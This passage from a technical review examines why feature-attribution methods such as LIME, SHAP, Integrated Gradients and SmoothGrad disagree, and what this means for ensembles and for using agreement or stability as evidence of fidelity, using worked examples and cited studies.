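The gradient methods split into two groups on the tabular data. Plain gradients agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, and Integrated Gradients agreed strongly with gradient × input, which multiplies each derivative by the feature's value. Agreement between the groups was poor, but this needn't mean that any method was wrong. For example, the linear model 2·x1 + x2 has slopes of (2, 1), but at the input (1, 10) the features' contributions measured from zero are (2, 10). Plain gradients and SmoothGrad correctly rank the first feature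 higher by slope, and the other two methods correctly rank the second higher by contribution.

Practitioners had no established way to resolve disagreements between explanations. Krishna and colleagues showed another 25 people pairs of explanations of the COMPAS network and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of the responses about resolving disagreements, people used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or didn't know what to do. They chose KernelSHAP in 66.7% of the disagreements that involved it, but this rate measures the method's reputation more than its fidelity.

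An earlier study of language models, *Order in the Court* (Neely, Schouten and colleagues, 2021), found little agreement. It compared five methods, including LIME and Integrated Gradients, using Kendall's τ, which is the share of feature pairs that two methods rank in the same order minus the share they rank in the opposite order. The mean τ across five datasets and two networks was 0.27. It was 0.43 for the recurrent network but only 0.11 for DistilBERT, a transformer.

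Neely and colleagues responded to papers that judged a new explanation method by its agreement with established ones. They argue that several different rankings may be equally faithful, since any ranking captures only part of a model's behaviour. In that case, low agreement makes good methods look bad, so they recommend testing quality directly instead.

Recent comparisons have also found partial agreement. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026) applies SHAP and LIME to a credit-risk model and finds that they share eight of their ten top features overall. Their rankings of those eight agree only weakly (τ = 0.43, p = 0.18), and SHAP ranks LIME's top feature, owning a home outright, eleventh. The paper had proposed that agreement would make the two methods more robust together, and it concludes that the evidence supports agreement on which features matter but not on their order.

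The method that agrees least with the others also varies by task. In *Let's Agree to Disagree* (2024), a study of text summarisation, it was LIME. Its pairwise rank agreement with attention weights was 0.54, close to the 0.5 expected by chance. Krishna and colleagues had earlier explained a news classifier and found that LIME agreed more with the other methods than KernelSHAP did.

### Noise or different questions?

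One interpretation of these results is that disagreement is noise around a correct explanation. Rieger and Hansen assume this when they argue for averaging, as do Xu and colleagues in the noise model they use to filter votes. *XALIGN* (2026), which presents a tool for comparing explanations visually, makes the weaker claim that agreement across methods is a practical sign that an explanation is robust. In its study of German credit data, features such as the loan's duration and amount showed similar patterns under LIME, KernelSHAP and TreeSHAP, a version of SHAP for tree models. But KernelSHAP and TreeSHAP are both meant to calculate Shapley values, so the three results aren't independent.

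The other reading is that the methods often compute different quantities. In their July 2026 taxonomy, Sarpong and Commey state as a principle that a disagreement is informative about the model only to the extent that the methods share four choices:

- the value function, which specifies what the model's output is when some features are unknown
- the baseline
- the path from the baseline to the input, for methods such as Integrated Gradients
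- the distribution of altered inputs

Changing only the value function can change an explanation substantially. Suppose a model's output equals feature 1, and feature 2 always has the same value as feature 1 in the data. For a prediction 10 points above average, one version of Shapley values fills in missing features without regard to the known ones, and attributes all 10 points to feature 1. Another version infers missing features from the known ones, and attributes 5 points to each feature because either can be inferred from the other. The first result shows which features the formula uses, and the second shows how informative each feature is about the output. Averaging the two attributes 7.5 points to feature 1 and 2.5 to feature 2, which measures neither of these things.

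The principle is a good warning against treating such differences as noise, but it goes too far if it means that methods with different choices can't reveal anything about the model. For the model f = 4·z1 + 2·z2·z3, LIME gives (4, 1, 1) and occlusion gives (4, 2, 2). This gap reveals the interaction between z2 and z3, because the two methods differ only in how they weight the masks and would agree if the model had no interactions. Disagreements are hard to interpret when methods differ in several choices at once, so changing one choice at a time can make them more useful.

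*GRANITE* (2026) attributes conflicts between comparable explanations to differences in how methods hide features and how they treat interactions. It then looks for regions of the data where the explanations agree. In its example, methods that hide features differently disagree even about a feature that enters the model linearly, because that feature depends on others in the data. Disagreement can therefore indicate correlated features as well as interactions.

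### Investigating a disagreement

Sarpong and Commey propose a four-step protocol for a user whose methods conflict:

1. Check that both methods explain the same output, such as the score of the same class, and use features of the same size.
2. Compare their value functions and baselines.
3. Measure each method's approximation error against a run with many more samples.
4. Report a substantive disagreement only if the methods still differ after the first three checks.

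The third step matters especially for LIME because its results vary between runs. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) measures how much SHAP and LIME explanations change when numerical features are grouped into bins. With five or more bins, LIME's explanations changed no more than they did between two runs on the same data. Anyone comparing single runs could have mistaken sampling noise for an effect of binning. LIME's local R² stayed almost constant even when the attributions differed, so checking it would not have revealed the differences.

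The protocol's steps omit the distribution of altered inputs, which the principle includes. On the small model, LIME and occlusion explain the same output with the same features and baseline, and both calculations are exact. They pass the first three steps, so under the fourth their disagreement would count as substantive, although it comes entirely from the weights on the masks. A fifth check, on how each method alters the input and weights the results, would detect this difference.

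A user who completes these checks may not need an ensemble. If the methods' results differ because of sampling error, more samples will help. If the methods estimate different quantities, the user can choose the method that estimates the relevant one. Averaging makes most sense when the methods estimate the same quantity with different errors.

### Agreement between related methods

Agreement between methods is stronger evidence when their errors are more independent. Suppose two methods each identify the most important of ten features correctly 70% of the time, and their wrong answers are spread evenly over the other nine. If their errors are independent and they pick the same feature, that feature is right 98% of the time, because they rarely make the same mistake. If the second method always copies the first, the figure stays at 70%. If it copies half the time and is otherwise independent,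 the figure is 79%.

LIME and KernelSHAP are similar methods because both fit a weighted linear regression to masked inputs. For any model that contains only single-feature effects and interactions between two features, equal-weight LIME and unpenalised KernelSHAP give identical scores if they use all the masks and the same fill for masked features. This follows from the algebra, whether or not the fill is sensible. The rank correlation of 0.90 that Krishna and colleagues found between the two methods on photographs is therefore weak evidence that either is faithful.

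Methods that look unrelated can be just as close. In *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations*, Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues (2021) studied C-LIME, a version of LIME for continuous features. It adds Gaussian noise to the input and fits an ordinary linear regression, without bins, closeness weights or a penalty. They proved that C-LIME and SmoothGrad give the same explanation in expectation if both use the same noise.

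With one feature and noise of variance σ², the proof rests on the identity

Cov(a, f(a)) / σ² = E[f′(a)]

Here a is the noisy input. The left side is C-LIME's score, the slope of the best-fitting line, and the right side is SmoothGrad's score, the average derivative. The two are equal by Stein's lemma, a standard result about Gaussian variables. If the small model's features can take any value, both methods give (4, 2, 2) at the input (1, 1, 1) for every noise width, while LIME with equally weighted masks gives (4, 1, 1).

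Any remaining difference between C-LIME and SmoothGrad is sampling error, so it is correct here to read their disagreement as noise. In the experiments, SmoothGrad needed fewer samples than C-LIME to converge. Once both have converged, their agreement confirms only the theorem. For the model x², explained at x = 0, both give a score of zero, although moving x by 1 in either direction raises the output by 1. A user might take the two zeros as proof that the feature is irrelevant.

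Some researchers allow for this kind of dependence when they report agreement. Neely and colleagues excluded comparisons between a method and its own SHAP approximation from their averages. For the recurrent network on film reviews, Integrated Gradients had a τ of 0.94 with Grad-SHAP, which derives from it, but only 0.65 with LIME. *MCIR* (2026) attributes the relatively high agreement between two of its comparison methods to their shared target, the loss of predictive accuracy, and doesn't treat agreement as a measure of correctness.

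### Does independence matter in practice?

Xu and colleagues conclude that a lack of independence does little harm to ensembles in practice, because training the models on separate data did not meaningfully change the combined explanations.

That result matters to people who combine explanations of several models to learn about the data. But the methods were the same in both conditions, so the experiment doesn't test whether ten methods that explain one model make independent errors.

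We would expect this null result if most of the shared error came from the methods. Suppose each explanation's error comes partly from the method and partly from the training data. Using separate datasets makes only the second part independent, so if that part is small, the combined explanation hardly changes.

A direct test would keep one model fixed and compare an ensemble of closely related methods with an equally large ensemble of less related methods whose individual fidelity is similar. If relatedness matters, the second ensemble's fidelity should exceed that of its members by more than the first's does. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) keeps the method, SHAP, fixed and changes the model to study a different question, why models that make the same predictions can have different explanations. Those explanations may all be faithful, because the models may use different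 features.

### When opposite signs cancel

Averaging can hide a feature that is important according to every method. *When Can You Trust Your Explanations?* (Vascotto, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of three methods that score a feature v, v and −2v. The scores average to zero, although each is at least v in size.

All three scores can be correct. Suppose a model's output is the applicant's income in thousands, and the applicant earns 30. Two methods use a baseline of 20 and each give income a score of +10. The third uses a baseline of 50 and gives −20. The average is zero, which suggests that income doesn't matter, even though it is the model's only input. Sarpong and Commey cite evidence that such conflicts occur in practice, where switching Integrated Gradients from a zero baseline to a mean baseline can reverse the signs of most features' scores.

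The guarantee for squared errors doesn't prevent this, because it only compares the error of the average with the average error of the individual methods. If the user wanted the comparison with an income of 20, two of the three methods are exactly right, but the average of all three is off by 10.

Vascotto and colleagues avoid the cancellation by averaging ranks, based on the absolute sizes of the scores, and adding a penalty for sign conflict:

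combined rank = (Σ wₗ·rₗ / Σ wₗ) · (1 + 0.15·n)

Here rₗ is the feature's rank under method l, wₗ is a weight, and n is the number of methods whose sign conflicts with the others. A lower combined rank means a more important feature. The table applies the formula to three features, with equal weights for simplicity:

| Feature | Scores from three methods | Plain average | Ranks | Combined rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
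| A | 2, 2, −4 | 0 | 2, 2, 1 | 1.92 |
| B | 3, 3, 1 | 2.33 | 1, 1, 2 | 1.33 |
| C | 1, 1, 0.5 | 0.83 | 3, 3, 3 | 3.00 |

The plain average puts feature A last, but the combined rank puts it second. The penalty raises A's rank from 1.67 to 1.92, which still keeps it ahead of C. The combined rank contains no signs or sizes, so we can't use it to predict how much the output will change.

The actual weights are unequal, which introduces a different risk. A method's weight grows as its score for a feature approaches zero, so a method that finds the feature unimportant has more influence on its combined rank. Suppose two methods give a feature a score of 1 and rank it first of ten, while a third gives it 0.01 and ranks it last. If the methods' scores are otherwise on the same scale, the third method has ten times the weight of each of the others, and the combined rank is 8.5. A single low score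 can therefore move a feature close to the bottom of the ranking even when the other two methods put it first.

Vascotto and colleagues tested the ensemble on eight tabular datasets, combining Integrated Gradients with DeepLIFT and LRP, two methods that pass the output score back through a network. They left out LIME because they considered it too unstable. They measured robustness as the average rank correlation between the explanation of an input and those of similar inputs. They did not measure fidelity. They also treat the best member's robustness as an upper limit for any ensemble, so the test gives no reason to prefer the ensemble to that member.

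The same group later returned to a plain average. In *Beyond single-model XAI*, Vascotto, Rodriguez and colleagues (2025) average explanations of three different models (nearest neighbours, a random forest and a neural network). They consider it an advantage that scores with conflicting signs shrink. This makes some sense if the average is meant to summarise what the models have in common. But a score of zero can then mean that the models use the feature in opposite ways, and it may describe none of them.

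### Using agreement as a score

Some ensembles use formulas that treat disagreement between methods as noise. Rieger and Hansen's AGG-Var, for example, divides each feature's average score by a measure of disagreement. If a feature's positive and negative scores cancel out, its average is zero and stays zero after the division.

Dividing by disagreement also favors redundant methods. On the small model, LIME and occlusion give feature 2 scores of 1 and 2, with a standard deviation of 0.5. With nine copies of LIME and one of occlusion, the standard deviation falls to 0.3. The methods now appear to agree more, although the extra copies add no information about the model. Near-copies, such as KernelSHAP with the same fill, have much the same effect.

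Others use agreement with LIME as a measure of fidelity. Baumhauer, Slijepcevic and Zeppelzauer (2021), in *Bounded logit attention*, trained a small module to select the parts of an image that a classifier needs. To check whether its maps were faithful to the original network, they divided each picture into a 7×7 grid, ran LIME with 1,000 random masks and correlated the rankings. They did the same for Grad-CAM:

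| Pictures | Learned map and LIME | Grad-CAM and LIME |
|---|---|---|
| Cats and dogs | 0.37 | 0.47 |
| Dog breeds | 0.47 | 0.33 |
| Birds | 0.37 | 0.08 |

Baumhauer and colleagues conclude that their maps are about as faithful as Grad-CAM's on the first two datasets and considerably more faithful on birds. They chose LIME as the reference because it is designed to be locally faithful, but they don't report how well its surrogates fit these networks.

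Even if LIME's ranking had a correlation of 0.8 with the correct one, a map's agreement with LIME would be weak evidence of its fidelity. A map with a correlation of 0.37 with LIME could have any correlation from −0.26 to 0.85 with the correct ranking, and a map with a correlation of 0.08 could have any from −0.53 to 0.66. These ranges overlap so much that the map that agrees less with LIME could easily be the more faithful one.

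A direct test would have needed almost no extra computation, because LIME had already recorded the network's output for 1,000 masked versions of each picture. Baumhauer and colleagues could have compared those outputs with the changes each map predicted. This comparison is called a faithfulness correlation, and it doesn't assume that LIME's explanation is correct.

Agreement becomes even less useful as a score if developers optimise it. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) adds consensus between explanation methods to a model's training objective, so developers can adjust how much the methods disagree. If this training makes the model simpler, for example closer to linear, its explanations may become more reliable. But they explain the new model, so their agreement doesn't show which method was right about the old one.

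### Stable explanations can be wrong

Agreement between repeated runs of one method has the same limits as agreement between related methods. *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026) tests this on a glass-box model, whose exact feature importances can be read directly from the model. KernelSHAP's ranking moved closer to the exact ranking as the number of explanation samples grew, with τ rising from 0.72 at 25 samples to 0.87 at 500. LIME's τ stayed at about 0.63 at every sample size, and its top ten features included about six of the exact top ten.

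Part of LIME's gap may arise because the reference measures global importance, while LIME's scores describe individual predictions. More samples did not close the gap. LIME's ranking settled but still differed from the exact importances, so a user who checked only whether it had settled would have missed the difference.

Some choices make an explanation more stable by discarding detail. Agarwal and colleagues prove that the explanations of C-LIME and SmoothGrad change more slowly between nearby inputs as the noise gets wider. For the model sin(10x), the slope varies between −10 and 10. With a noise width of 0.5, both methods give a score below 0.0001 in absolute value at every input. The explanation is almost perfectly stable, but a user can't use it to predict the effect of a small change to x.

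Stability can also depend on the method used to measure it. Elangovan and Ting (2026), in *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model*, compared the heat maps of three chest X-ray networks before and after fine-tuning. They used 2,430 pictures that all three networks classified correctly both times. The scores are the overlap between the earlier and later maps:

| Network | LayerCAM | Grad-CAM++ |
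|---|---|---|
| InceptionV3 | 0.777 | 0.643 |
| DenseNet201 | 0.699 | 0.690 |
| ResNet50V2 | 0.519 | 0.383 |

InceptionV3 looks most stable under LayerCAM and DenseNet201 under Grad-CAM++, although both methods are related to Grad-CAM. For COVID-19 images, InceptionV3's overlap was 0.720 under LayerCAM but 0.404 under Grad-CAM++. Elangovan and Ting argue that a claim about stability must name the attribution method, and they criticise using ensembles to average out such differences instead of studying them.

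They regard DenseNet201 as robust across methods because its two stability scores are nearly equal. But two equally stable methods may still highlight different regions, since each could return to its own region after fine-tuning. A low score also doesn't prove that an explanation is bad. Fine-tuning changes a network's weights, so a faithful map may have to change with them, and a map that stayed the same could fail to show a real change in what the network uses.
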